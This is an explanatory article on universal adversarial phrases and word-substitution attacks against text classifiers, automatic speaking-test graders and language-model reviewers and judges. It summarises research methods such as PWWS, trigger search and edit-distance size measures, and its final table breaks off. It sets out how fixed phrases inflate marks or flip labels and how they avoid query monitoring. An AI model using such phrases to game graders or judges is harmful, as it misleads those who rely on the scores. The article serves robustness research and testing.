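# Universal adversarial phrases: fooling a text model by adding the same words to every input

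## What it means for one phrase to fool a text model

A universal adversarial phrase is a fixed sequence of words that, added to any input, pushes a text model towards a wrong output. The model may be an automatic grader, a classifier that assigns labels such as "spam" or "positive review", or a large language model that does either job.

A candidate in an English speaking test could answer each question honestly and then end every answer with the same six memorised words, which add nothing to the answer. Raina, Gales and Knill (2020) tried this on an automatic grader in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Spoken Language Assessment Systems*. The mean mark across 202 speakers rose by almost a full grade, from 3.49 to 4.33 on a scale from 0 to 6, while random phrases brought no gain. They added the phrase to transcripts, and no real candidate used it.

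### Adversarial examples

The lengthened answers are adversarial examples: inputs changed slightly so that a model errs although the correct answer has not changed. For a classifier F, Raina and Gales (2022), in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, put the definition into two conditions:

F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)

G(x, x + δ) ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, F(x) is the label the model gives it, and δ is the change, often called a perturbation. G measures the distance between the original and the changed input, and ε is the largest distance that counts as small. Without the second condition, the first would be trivial to meet, since anyone can change the label by replacing a positive review with a negative one.

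Neither condition involves the correct answer, so a tester has to account for it separately. If the model had already mislabeled x, the new label may be a correction. If δ changes the meaning, as adding "in fact I hated it" to a review can, the model should change its label. Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026), in *FlipJev*, handled both problems with simple rules when they attacked Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a developer's answer options instead of writing text. They attacked only decisions that were correct and confident, and they didn't allow the added text to contain any word that names the subject of the question. For a question about whether a news item is about sports, the barred words included "team" and "league".

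Such attacks on text are older than the current generation of models. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces them to work on spam filters in 2004. The name came later, from work on images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network give it a label they chose. In one comparison on handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable. Changes found by search were roughly a sixteenth as large, but the network got every digit wrong. The direction of a change matters much more than its size, so random phrases are a useful control when testing a text model.

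Two quantities guide such a search. The *loss* is a number that measures how badly a model's output fits a given label: close to zero if the model gives that label with confidence, large if it favors another. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's internal numbers, its weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input. The *gradient* of the loss with respect to the input gives, for every number in the input, the direction and the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose a little. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built a one-step attack from it:

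δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, θ the weights and y the correct label. Every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixel values, to explain why such tiny steps do harm. If there are n weights of average size m, then n well-chosen steps of size ε move the sum by ε·m·n. With ε = 0.01, m = 0.1 and 100,000 pixel values, the sum moves by 100, although no pixel value moves by more than 0.01. They think neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. In one of their demonstrations, steps no larger than the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a picture.

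### Targets and access

An attack is *untargeted* if any wrong label counts as a success, and *targeted* if the attacker picks a label t in advance and needs F(x + δ) = t. For a model with two labels, these are the same, because each input has only one wrong label. With more labels, a phrase's targeted success rate can't exceed its untargeted rate on the same inputs, because every input pushed to a wrong target label also counts as an untargeted success. A grader gives a mark instead of a label, so the attacker wants the mark to be as high as possible.

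Before a test, the tester also has to decide how much of the model the attacker can see. With white-box access, the tester sees the weights and can compute gradients. Few outsiders have this much access, but NIST's reason for testing this way is that it exposes the system to a worst-case adversary. With black-box access, the tester sees only outputs. Some services return a probability for every label, so a searcher can tell whether a new attempt came closer. Others return only the final label, which gives the search much less guidance. Access can also fall between these two, as when an attacker knows a model's design but not its weights.

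An attacker without useful access to the target model can search for a phrase using a different model, called a surrogate, and then try it on the target. If the phrase fools the target too, researchers call this *transfer*.

### One pattern for many pictures

All the image attacks so far need a new calculation for every picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, asked whether a single pattern of pixel changes, added to nearly any photograph, would do. They looked for a pattern v that satisfies

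‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

P( F(x + v) ≠ F(x) ) ≥ 1 − τ

where x is a picture drawn at random from natural images. The first line limits the size of the pattern. The second requires it to change the label of at least a share 1 − τ of all pictures, so τ is the share on which it may fail. In an ordinary attack the picture comes first and the attacker tailors a change to it. Here the change comes first and has to cope with whatever picture turns up. "Universal" therefore describes the change, which is the same for every input. It does not mean that the attack works on every input.

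Their method starts from a blank pattern and goes through a set of training pictures one at a time. If the current pattern doesn't change a picture's label, the method finds the smallest further change that would do so, adds it to the pattern, and trims the result back to the size limit. It makes several passes over the set, stopping once the pattern fools the desired share of the pictures.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 pictures to compute patterns for each of six networks, changing no pixel value by more than 10 (the largest value in a typical picture is about 250). They then added each pattern to 50,000 held-out inputs, meaning pictures that had played no part in the search. This changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of those pictures, depending on the network, which shows that the patterns also worked on pictures they were not built from. For one network, GoogLeNet,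 a pattern built from only 500 pictures still changed more than 30% of the labels, even though the network had 1,000 possible labels, many of which had no picture in the set.

Shuffling the same training pictures into a different order produced clearly different patterns that also worked, so a developer who blocks one known pattern has not removed the weakness.

These percentages count all changed labels, including some that were wrong before the attack. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, call this measure the fooling ratio and describe it as the most widely used one for images. A tester usually wants the *fooling rate*, used here to mean the share of originally correct predictions that become wrong. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 inputs and an attack changes 60 labels, 50 of them previously correct. The fooling ratio is 60%, but the fooling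 rate is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. The targeted version of the ratio counts every attacked input that ends up with the target label, including any that had that label from the start, which a careful tester leaves out.

### Why the method does not carry over to text

Every picture fed to an image classifier has the same size, so each is a list of numbers of the same length. A pattern of that length can be added to any picture by simple arithmetic, pixel by pixel. Raina and Gales stress that text, by contrast, is discrete and sequential. This causes problems at each step of the image method.

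A language model reads text as *tokens*, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters, all from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers it uses in its calculations. A tester with white-box access can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each embedding. But a small step along the gradient leads to a point between the embeddings of real tokens, which doesn't correspond to any token. An attacker who can only write text has to replace one whole token with another. The gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it only roughly predicts the effect of replacing a token. Trying every phrase is impractical, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁴ different six-word phrases.

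Differences in length are a separate obstacle. If one candidate's answer has 12 words and another's has 80, you can apply an instruction like "change the fortieth word" only to the second.

The size of a change is also harder to define for text than for images, because a word can't be changed by one part in 250 as a pixel can. One could measure the distance between embeddings, but Raina and Gales warn that limiting this distance may not keep the change inconspicuous in the text itself. The simplest substitute is to count the words inserted, deleted or replaced. Even a few such edits are easy to see, such as six stray words at the end of an answer, whereas a faint pixel pattern can go unnoticed. A definition for text therefore relies mainly on the requirement that the correct answer stays the same, and the danger is greatest where nobody reads the input before the model's output takes effect.

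To get around the problem of length, an attacker can leave the original text unchanged and add the same words before or after it. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) presented such phrases as a text version of the universal image pattern. Three words placed before film reviews cut one model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

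### Why a shared phrase is the greater threat

An attacker can search for a universal phrase once and reuse it, instead of starting again with each new text. Liu and colleagues tested this on Jev by searching for one phrase on each of nine datasets, which ranged from news items to patents and court decisions, using ten documents per search. They then added the phrases to held-out documents without querying Jev further to improve them. The phrases reversed 114 of 264 correct decisions, or 43%, while a neutral note reversed none. The rate ranged from 10% on two of the datasets to 67% on patents.

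For comparison, a separate search for each of 180 documents from the same datasets, with up to 2,000 queries per document, succeeded on only 58 (32%). The universal search could test up to 5,000 candidate phrases on ten documents each, or about 50,000 queries. If both searches use all their queries, finding a universal phrase takes as many queries as 25 separate attacks, but the phrase can then be added to more documents without any further search queries.

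Universal phrases also make it less effective to detect attacks by monitoring queries. Raina and colleagues point out that a black-box attack is easy to detect if it needs a large number of queries. With a universal phrase, the attacker needs those queries only once, to find the phrase. If the search took place on a surrogate model, the operator of the target system may never see it. Anyone who then uses the phrase submits a single input, as an ordinary user would.

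The person who uses a universal phrase doesn't have to be the one who found it. Wallace and colleagues note that such a phrase can circulate widely and let anyone fool the model. In the speaking test, finding the six words took programming and a trained grader, but using them only requires remembering them. Judging the risk by how few people could carry out the search would therefore underestimate it.

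The remaining reason is that these phrases help diagnose a model's faults, which matters here more than their use in attacks. When a tailored change fools a model on one review, the cause may be something peculiar to that review. A phrase that works on thousands of inputs cannot depend on the details of any of them, so it points to something the model does in general. Wallace and colleagues used phrases in this way on models that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Among pairs in which the second sentence did follow, putting "nobody" before it made one model label 99.43% as contradictions. Using "championship" instead cut the accuracy of three different models on such pairs from about 90% to below 1%. That result is hard to explain by a real change in the sentence's meaning, since "championship" is not a negative word like "nobody".

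## Why word substitutions fit one sentence and an added phrase fits them all

The phrases described so far are used in *concatenation attacks*, which add words to a text without changing the original ones. Many other attacks on text are *substitution attacks*, which replace chosen words, usually with synonyms. Substitution seems better for avoiding notice, since it adds no words and keeps most of the text's meaning. But replacements that fool a model on one text usually don't work on another.

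### A substitution attack, step by step

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced a substitution attack called PWWS in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. It needs only black-box access to a classifier that returns probabilities. For a text x with words w₁, …, w_L and correct label y, the attacker proceeds as follows.

1. Look up the synonyms of each word wᵢ in WordNet, a large database of English words. Try each synonym in the text and keep the one that lowers the probability of the correct label most. Call this drop ΔPᵢ.
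2. Measure how much the prediction depends on the original word, its *saliency*, by putting an "unknown word" marker in its place: Sᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with wᵢ unknown).
3. Give each word the score Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ · ΔPᵢ, where softmax(S)ᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ). The softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. Make the replacements one at a time, starting with the highest score, until the model changes its label.

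Names of people, places and organisations rarely have synonyms, so the attacker can also replace a name with another of the same type, choosing the most frequent one that never occurs in texts with the correct label.

Raina and Gales describe a version that stops after a fixed number of replacements, N. If the attacker replaces the words at positions n₁, …, n_N, the attacked text is

w₁, …, w₍n₁−1₎, w′₁, w₍n₁+1₎, …, w₍n_N−1₎, w′_N, w₍n_N+1₎, …, w_L

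It still has L words. All the others stay where they were.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives the review "This film is delightful and the songs are superb" a 90% probability of being positive. Hiding "delightful" lowers this to 60%, hiding "superb" lowers it to 65%, and hiding any other word makes no difference. The saliencies are therefore 0.30, 0.25 and seven zeros, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.140, 0.133 and 0.104 for each of the other words. The most damaging synonym for "delightful" is "delicious", which lowers the probability by 0.28. For "superb" it is "brilliant", which lowers it by 0.15, and for "film" it is "picture", which lowers it by 0.02. Multiplying each word's weight by its drop gives scores of 0.039, 0.020 and 0.002. The attacker therefore replaces "delightful" first, which lowers the probability to 62%, and then "superb", which lowers it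 to 45% and changes the label. The attacked review is "This film is delicious and the songs are brilliant", with N = 2 and replacements at positions 4 and 9.

The weights in this example hardly differ, and they can never differ much within one text. Each saliency is the same number minus some probability, so any two differ by at most 1, and the largest weight is at most e ≈ 2.7 times the smallest. The order therefore depends mainly on how much damage the best synonym does. This matches what Ren and colleagues found. When they ranked words by saliency alone, the attack on one network trained on film reviews had to replace 14.4% of the words, compared with 3.8% for PWWS.

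For a review of average length in that dataset, 3.8% is about 12 words. Those replacements cut the network's accuracy from 86.6% to 5.5%. Replacing 22% of the words with randomly chosen synonyms only lowered it to 45.4%. News items were harder to attack, and a network of the same kind was still 56.7% accurate on them. The swapped names do not explain the results on film reviews. Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, ran PWWS without swapping names and still cut a similar network's accuracy from 87.6% to 13.5%.

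### Why the replacements do not carry over

The same substitutions fail on the review "I loved every minute". It has no ninth word, and replacing its fourth gives "I loved every delicious", which isn't English. Searching for the original words instead of their positions doesn't help, because the review contains neither "delightful" nor "superb". The attacker has to start again, probably with "loved", and needs new queries for every word and every synonym.

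The notation in Wang and Wang's paper makes the difficulty easy to see. Each word of the attacked text is

w′ᵢ = wᵢ, if wᵢ is not in C

w′ᵢ = a word from Sᵢ, if wᵢ is in C

where C is the set of words to replace and Sᵢ is now the set of synonyms of wᵢ. Both sets come from the text under attack, so a different text brings different words and different synonyms. Ren and colleagues' own examples vary in the same way. They list three positive reviews that a single replacement turned negative, and each needed a different one: "laughable" for "funny", "tremendous" for "fantastic" and "big" for "great".

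Raina and Gales conclude that such an attack "cannot easily be generalised" to a universal one. Concatenation is the simple solution they describe:

w₁, …, w_L → w₁, …, w_L, w′₁, …, w′_N

The added words w′₁, …, w′_N are the same for every text, and the formula works for any length L. An arbitrary phrase like "green table Tuesday" can follow "I loved every minute", the longer review, or a whole newspaper. Unlike a replacement in the middle of a sentence, the phrase doesn't have to fit the grammar of the words around it. Both attacks make N edits, so a tester can compare them at equal size.

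A phrase can be added to a text of any length, but if it comes at the end of a very long text, it may never reach the model, because many models process a limited number of tokens and drop the rest. A tester who sees a phrase fail on long inputs should check whether the phrase was cut off before concluding that the model is robust to it. Putting the phrase at the start avoids the problem.

### Added sentences before universal phrases

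Researchers were adding text to fool models before they looked for one addition that would work everywhere. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, worked with models that read a paragraph p and a question q, and answer with a few words from the paragraph. Their "concatenative adversaries" add a sentence s to the end of the paragraph and leave the question and the correct answer a alone:

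(p, q, a) → (p + s, q, a)

They chose the end partly because a sentence added in the middle could separate a pronoun from the person it refers to. They decided against the beginning because readers expect the first sentence to introduce the topic.

In their main attack, the added sentence resembles the question but doesn't answer it. For "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", the correct answer is Prague. A program changes the name and the year, makes up an answer of the right type and turns the result into a statement: "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." Crowdworkers correct the grammar and remove unsuitable sentences, and the attack uses the remaining sentence that produces the model's worst answer. Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures how well the words of an answer match the correct ones, fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

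In another version, the added text doesn't have to be grammatical. The method starts with ten random words and replaces them one by one with common English words or words from the question, checking the model's output after each change. This lowered the average score of four models from 75.7 to 6.7. When Jia and Liang used only common words, the average was 46.1.

All of these additions depend on the question. Even a simpler version that adds a random approved sentence, without consulting the model, uses a sentence written for that question. Jia and Liang call this version "model-independent" because the sentence is the same for every model, but it isn't universal, since a universal phrase has to be the same for every question.

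The same is true of the two papers that Raina and Gales cite as earlier examples of concatenation. In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) built misleading sentences from each question to train a model to resist them, and placed these sentences at random positions. A model trained with the misleading sentence always last scored 79.6 when it came last but only 52.0 when it came first. A model trained with random positions scored 77.0 and 77.5, respectively.

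Blohm, Jagfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, added ten words to film plots, again with a separate search for each question. Their models had to choose one of five answers, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The effect depended heavily on where the added words came from:

| Words available to the search | Accuracy, convolutional models | Accuracy, recurrent models |
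|---|---|---|
| No added words | 76.9% | 81.1% |
| Common words | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Common words and words from the question | 57.4% | 68.1% |
| The above and words from the wrong answers | 13.6% | 23.2% |

Most of the damage came from words taken from each question and its answers, and a fixed phrase can't change to match each input. Common words had little effect here, but they might do more damage with a longer search. Blohm and colleagues ran only two rounds of search because of the computation required. Jia and Liang, who allowed more rounds on other models and data, did far more harm with common words alone.

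The attacks in these papers added words, but not a fixed phrase. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues searched for fixed phrases to attack reading comprehension models. They looked for one phrase per type of question that could go in front of any paragraph and that contained an answer of their choice. On "where" questions, one model gave exactly the planted answer, "new york", 46.7% of the time. Each phrase was universal only within its question type.

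### Substitutions that come close to being universal

Several studies have made substitutions that don't have to start from scratch with each text. They test how far Raina and Gales's claim holds.

The most direct way to reuse a substitution across texts is to write it as a rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for rules such as "replace *movie* with *film*". They translated sentences into other languages and back to get paraphrases, selected those that changed a model's prediction, and turned the differences into rules. They kept only the rules that preserved the meaning in at least 90% of cases. These rules are fixed in advance, but each applies only to texts that contain the words it replaces.

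Individually, the rules had small effects. Replacing "movie" with "film" reversed 2% of a sentiment classifier's correct predictions, and the most damaging of the listed rules for that classifier, "is" to "was", reversed 4%. One way to understand such figures is to split them:

fooling rate = share of texts that contain the target × fooling rate among those texts

A rule whose target occurs in 5% of texts can fool a model on at most 5% of them. An added phrase has no such limit because it can be added to every text. But a rule that applies widely can still have a weak effect. One of Ribeiro and colleagues' rules for a question-answering model turns "?" into "??". This rule only adds a character, and it applies to nearly every written question, but it reversed only 3% of correct answers.

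Blohm and colleagues also tried fixed substitutions. They wrote 51 rules by hand for frequent words, each meant to preserve meaning and grammar in every context. The rules changed 25% of the questions and lowered the accuracy of the convolutional models, voting together, from 82.6% to 81.7%. The entire drop came from the changed questions, on which accuracy fell by roughly 3.4 points. This is a small effect, but they chose the rules to preserve meaning and did not search for the most harmful ones.

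Raina and Gales (2022), in *Gender Bias and Universal Substitution Adversarial Attacks on Grammatical Error Correction Systems*, searched for word substitutions that could be reused across sentences. A language test can measure fluency by the number of corrections a grammar corrector makes, so a candidate would want the corrector to miss mistakes. They built a fixed list of replacements for 14 frequent words, choosing each to minimise corrections on one set of learners' sentences. On two other datasets, the average number of corrections in sentences containing at least one of the 14 words fell from 2.67 to 2.51 and from 2.55 to 2.44.

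A simpler attack in the same paper, which replaces male pronouns and titles with female ones, shows how much this choice of sentences matters. In one test set, corrections fell by about 7% among the 40 affected sentences, but the average across all 2,734 sentences fell only from 1.428 to 1.425. The list also isn't limited to synonyms. For example, it replaces "life" with "metamorphosis", which doesn't change a sentence's grammar but usually ruins its meaning.

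An attacker who doesn't need to keep the meaning can use the same substitute word in every text. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, attacked models that match pictures with captions. They looked for a single word that disturbed many captions when it replaced another word. Because every caption has at least one word, the attacker can then put this word into any of them, replacing either a random word or the most important one.

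Zhang and colleagues usually altered the pictures too, but they also report results for changing only the text, by replacing the caption's most important word with the universal word. When the models searched for a picture by its caption, this attack succeeded in 58% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. Six of the seven models were not used to find the universal word. The result is much stronger than those for rules and lists. But a caption that loses its most important word may no longer describe its picture, in which case a failed search isn't the model's mistake. To separate the two effects, a tester could put a neutral word in the same place and measure how often the search still fails.

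Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, avoided words altogether. They added one small vector δ to the embedding of every token:

e₁, …, e_m → e₁ + δ, …, e_m + δ

Adding the same vector, δ, to every token's embedding solves the problem of length, because a longer text gets more copies of δ. At the largest size tested, δ cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 92.9% to 58.5%, while a random vector of the same size did no harm. This result is close to the universal image pattern and shows that a fixed change to every token can mislead a model. However, the shifted embeddings need not correspond to any real words, so nobody can type them into a text box.

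To get real text, Gao and Oates also had to find the nearest other token to each shifted token in the vocabulary, which gave them a fixed list of replacements. In each input, they then replaced the token that was farthest from its replacement. The edit therefore still depends on the input, even though the vector and the list are universal.

Raina and Gales's claim therefore holds for attacks like PWWS, which choose positions and synonyms to suit one text, but it doesn't establish that a universal attack has to add words. An instruction like "replace the last word with *table*" works for texts of any length, and the attack on captions shows that a universal replacement can be effective. It is difficult, however, to change every text while keeping its meaning. Substitution rules that preserve meaning leave many texts unchanged, while putting the same word into every text removes whatever word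 it replaces. Concatenation avoids this conflict because it keeps all the original words, although the added ones can still change what the text means.

### Keeping the correct answer unchanged

An added phrase changes the correct answer if a careful reader would label the longer text differently. The phrase can add evidence of its own. If someone puts "amazing" in front of a lukewarm review, a classifier that calls the result positive may be right. A phrase can also change how a reader understands the original words. Adding "said nobody ever" to "I loved every minute" reverses its meaning, although none of the three added words expresses an opinion.

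The search for a phrase makes this problem more likely because it selects any words that push the model towards the target label, and the easiest to find are often those that really support that label. For their attack on film reviews, Wallace and colleagues therefore barred every word on a published list of sentiment words, which limited the search to words that ought to be irrelevant. Questions about a text's topic need a different list. In the attack on Jev described earlier, Liu and colleagues barred words that name the subject of the question.

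Such lists apply to words one at a time, so "said nobody ever" would pass. Someone still has to read the finished phrase together with a sample of inputs. That is less work than checking a substitution attack, which changes each text differently. PWWS also favors words that strongly affect the prediction, and these are often central to the meaning. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a reviewer gives a film "1/10", and the attack replaces this rating with "7", which changes the model's label from negative to positive. The rest of the review is still unfavorable, but a rating of 7 does suggest a positive review.

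Gao and Oates give a clearer case, in which a model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English. One of their attacks changed "the bears sniffed" to "a bears sniffed", and the model correctly switched from "acceptable" to "unacceptable". They concede that many of their altered sentences are probably not acceptable English, so a lower score is to be expected.

In reading comprehension, an added sentence might answer the question. Jia and Liang guarded against this by changing at least one important word, so that the sentence would be about something else. They then checked 100 of the sentences that had fooled one model and found one failure, in which the program had replaced "Muslim" with the closely related "Islamic". They took no precautions with ungrammatical word sequences, which rarely mean anything definite enough to contradict the paragraph, and found no failures among 100.

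Graders are an easier case because the correct mark doesn't have to stay the same, as long as the added words don't justify a higher one. Six irrelevant words at the end of a spoken answer might justify a slightly lower mark, but any rise is an error.

The best check is to give people the same attacked texts as the model. Ren and colleagues gave people 100 film reviews and their altered versions. People's accuracy fell from 98% on the originals to 93% on the altered reviews, while the model's fell from 99% to 22%. When Jia and Liang added one random approved sentence, people's F1 score fell from 92.6 to 89.2. With the most damaging of several sentences for each question, it fell to 79.5, but part of that drop comes from the procedure. When several groups of people answer versions of the same question and only the worst result counts, ordinary mistakes lower the score even if the added sentences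 mislead nobody.

Jia and Liang found that when a model went wrong on an attacked paragraph, it took its answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. For people who had answered correctly before the attack, the figure was 27.3%.

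## Measuring the size of the attack in edits

The definition of an adversarial example requires the change to be small, G(x, x + δ) ≤ ε, but leaves open what G should measure when x is a text. Raina and Gales count edits:

E(x, x′) ≤ N

Here x′ is the attacked text, and E(x, x′) is the smallest number of edits that turn x into x′. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word. N is the largest number of edits the tester allows. Raina and Gales also use N for the size of a particular attack, since their attacks use all N edits.

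The names of the edits vary between papers. Raina and Gales list them as "swap/addition/deletion", where a swap replaces one word with another. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, use "swap" for exchanging two neighboring letters, as in "Taem" for "Team". Exchanging two letters this way counts as two edits, one for each changed letter, unless the tester uses a variant of the count that treats it as one.

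### Finding the smallest number

There are many ways to turn one text into another, and an attacker could always delete everything and start again. The count therefore uses the shortest way. Its length is the Levenshtein distance, after the Soviet mathematician who introduced it in 1965. A program can find it by solving the problem for the beginnings of the two texts and working up to the whole. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of the original and the first j words of the attacked text. Then

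D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j

D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

where c is 0 if word i of the original is the same as word j of the attacked text, and 1 if it isn't. The options in the brackets are to delete word i, to insert word j, or to pair the two words, which costs a replacement if they differ.

Suppose an attacker turns "I loved it" into "I liked it Tuesday". The original runs down the side of the table and the attacked text along the top:

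| | (nothing) | I | liked | it | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| I | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| loved | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| it | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the cell for "loved" and "liked", a deletion or an insertion would give 2, but a replacement gives 0 + 1 = 1. The word "it" is the same in both texts, so its cell copies the 1 from the cell diagonally above. Inserting "Tuesday" adds one more edit, so the bottom right cell, which gives the distance between the whole texts, is 2.

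### The cost of added and replaced words

If an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, the edit distance between a text and the same text with N words added is always exactly N. Inserting the words one at a time takes N edits, and fewer can't be enough because each edit lengthens the text by at most one word.

This proof doesn't depend on which words the attacker adds, where they go or how long the text is. Adding a six-word phrase to the start or end of an answer counts as six edits, whether the answer has 12 words or 80.

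Replacing N words counts as at most N edits, because there may be a shorter way to reach the same result. Turning "a b a b" into "b a b a" changes all four words, but deleting the first "a" and adding an "a" at the end does it in two edits. One edit wouldn't be enough. Both texts have four words, so a single edit would have to be a replacement, which changes only one position.

Such shortcuts are rare in practice, because the new words would have to match their neighbors in the original. Raina and Gales treat N replaced words as N edits. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) more carefully describes its texts with three replaced words as being at edit distance "at most 3". Either way, the attack stays within a limit of N edits.

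### Equal counts, unequal strength

Raina and Gales used attacks of very different sizes on their five datasets. The effect is the fooling rate for the classifiers and the average rise in the mark, which is on a scale from 0 to 6, for the speaking test.

| Texts | Attack | N | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Replaced words | 25 | 0.70 |
| Encyclopedia entries | Replaced words | 25 | 0.52 |
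| News items | Replaced words | 40 | 0.65 |
| Tweets | Replaced words | 6 | 0.77 |
| Tweets | Added words | 3 | 0.59 |
| Speaking-test transcripts | Added words | 3 | +0.51 points |

Attacks of 25 edits fooled the film review classifier much more often than the encyclopedia entry classifier. The largest attack, on news items, was weaker than an attack of six replacements on tweets. Differences in the texts, the models and the number of possible labels (from 2 for reviews to 14 for encyclopedia entries) may all contribute to these results.

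Even the two attacks on tweets don't show whether adding or replacing words does more damage per edit. Adding words reached three quarters of the replacement attack's fooling rate with half the edits, although the added words were the same for every tweet. But the replacements had to be synonyms, a restriction that doesn't apply to added words.

A better comparison keeps the phrase fixed. The six words that Raina and colleagues added to spoken answers raised the average mark by 0.84 points at the end of the answer, 0.64 in the middle and 0.59 at the start. On another grader, which uses features designed by experts, they raised it by only 0.14 points, even at the end. All these attacks have size 6 because size measures only how much the attacker changed, so their effect has to be tested separately.

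The effect also grows more slowly than N, partly because marks can't go above 6. A 20-word phrase raised the average mark by 2.2 points, to about 5.7, while a six-word phrase raised it by 0.84. The longer phrase had 3.3 times as many words but produced only 2.6 times the gain.

### Size relative to the text

Six edits change a tweet far more than they change a novel, so a tester should report the length of the inputs beside N. The spoken answers averaged 79 words, so the six-word phrase lengthens an average answer by about 8%. It would lengthen a 12-word answer by 50%.

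The attack can also be compared with the errors already in the transcripts, which came from a speech recogniser with a word error rate of 19.5%. This rate is the number of word edits needed to turn the recognised words into the spoken ones, divided by the number of words spoken. For a 79-word answer, it comes to about 15 edits. The attack makes fewer than half as many, but the attacker chooses them to raise the mark.

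A percentage alone can also mislead. The suffixes that Liu and colleagues found for Jev have 10 to 27 tokens, or about 0.5% of a full scientific paper or court decision, yet they reversed 50% of the correct decisions on held-out papers and 57% on court decisions. A limit such as "at most 1% of the text" would have allowed these suffixes but ruled out adding a single word to a 79-word answer.

The percentage also depends on what the tester divides by. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which attacks language models that review scientific papers, counts only the sentences that the attack changed and divides the number of changed characters by the average length of the original and altered sentence. Attacks that replaced words changed about 7% to 14% of the text by this measure. Dividing by the length of the whole paper would give a smaller figure if most sentences stayed the same.

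### Characters, words or tokens

So far, the formula has counted edits to words, but a tester can also apply it to characters or to a model's tokens. The choice of unit matters because an attack that is small in one unit can be large in another.

Counting changed characters can underestimate how much information a misspelling removes. Many older models have a fixed list of words and treat everything else as "unknown", so one wrong letter removes the whole word. Gao and colleagues attacked classifiers by changing a letter or two in the most important words, for example "herat" for "heart". On average, these attacks lowered the accuracy of a model that reads words by 68%, compared with 48% for one that reads characters. The second model was also a different kind of network, so reading characters instead of words may not explain all of the difference.

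An attacker limited to a number of words can instead choose long ones. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) lists universal phrases of one to four words that raise the scores language models give to texts, and some of the two-word phrases have about 30 characters. A model usually splits a long, rare word into several tokens, so the attacker can add more tokens than words.

An attacker can also reduce the number of word edits by leaving out spaces. Adding "green table Tuesday" to a text takes three word edits, or 20 character edits including the space before each word. Adding "greentableTuesday" takes only one word edit if the program separates words at spaces, but still takes 18 character edits. The model's tokenizer probably has no single token for this string and would have to split it into several.

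Liu and colleagues closed this loophole by limiting their suffixes to 32 tokens rather than to a number of words. How Jev splits text into tokens isn't public, so they counted with another developer's published tokeniser. Different tokenisers can split the same phrase differently, so a token count means little unless the tester names the tokeniser used.

Some changes don't appear in a word count. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a library of 68 small changes to text, includes doubled spaces, altered capital letters and letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. A program that ignores spacing and capitals would report zero edits for the first two, but the model may receive different tokens. Tran gives examples in which a doubled space changes a model's answer to a multiple-choice question from right to wrong. In others, the answer changes when a word is swapped for a similar one but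 the number of tokens stays the same, so comparing only the lengths of the token sequences would miss the edit.

Even character counts can vary, since a computer can store "é" as one symbol or as an "e" followed by an accent. A tester should therefore convert all texts to the same form before counting.

The right unit depends on what the attacker can control. In the speaking test, words are the natural unit because the grader receives words from the recogniser's fixed vocabulary, so a candidate can't introduce a misspelling. Someone who submits a written document can use any character, so a limit in tokens or characters is safer.

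### What an edit count leaves out

An edit count doesn't measure meaning. Inserting "not" is a single edit, while a faithful paraphrase may replace half the words. Michel and colleagues studied this problem in machine translation. They argue that a good attack preserves the meaning of the original sentence and destroys the meaning of the translation, and they combine the two in one score:

success = s + d

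Here s is the similarity between the original and the attacked sentence, from 0 to 1, and d is the share of the translation's quality that is lost. If s + d is above 1, the attack damaged the translation more than it damaged the sentence. The similarity is a chrF score, which measures how many short sequences of characters two texts share.

They limited every attack to three replaced words but varied the words the attacker could use. These are their results for one model that translates French into English:

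| Allowed replacements | Similarity (s) | Loss (d) | Success (s + d) |
|---|---|---|---|
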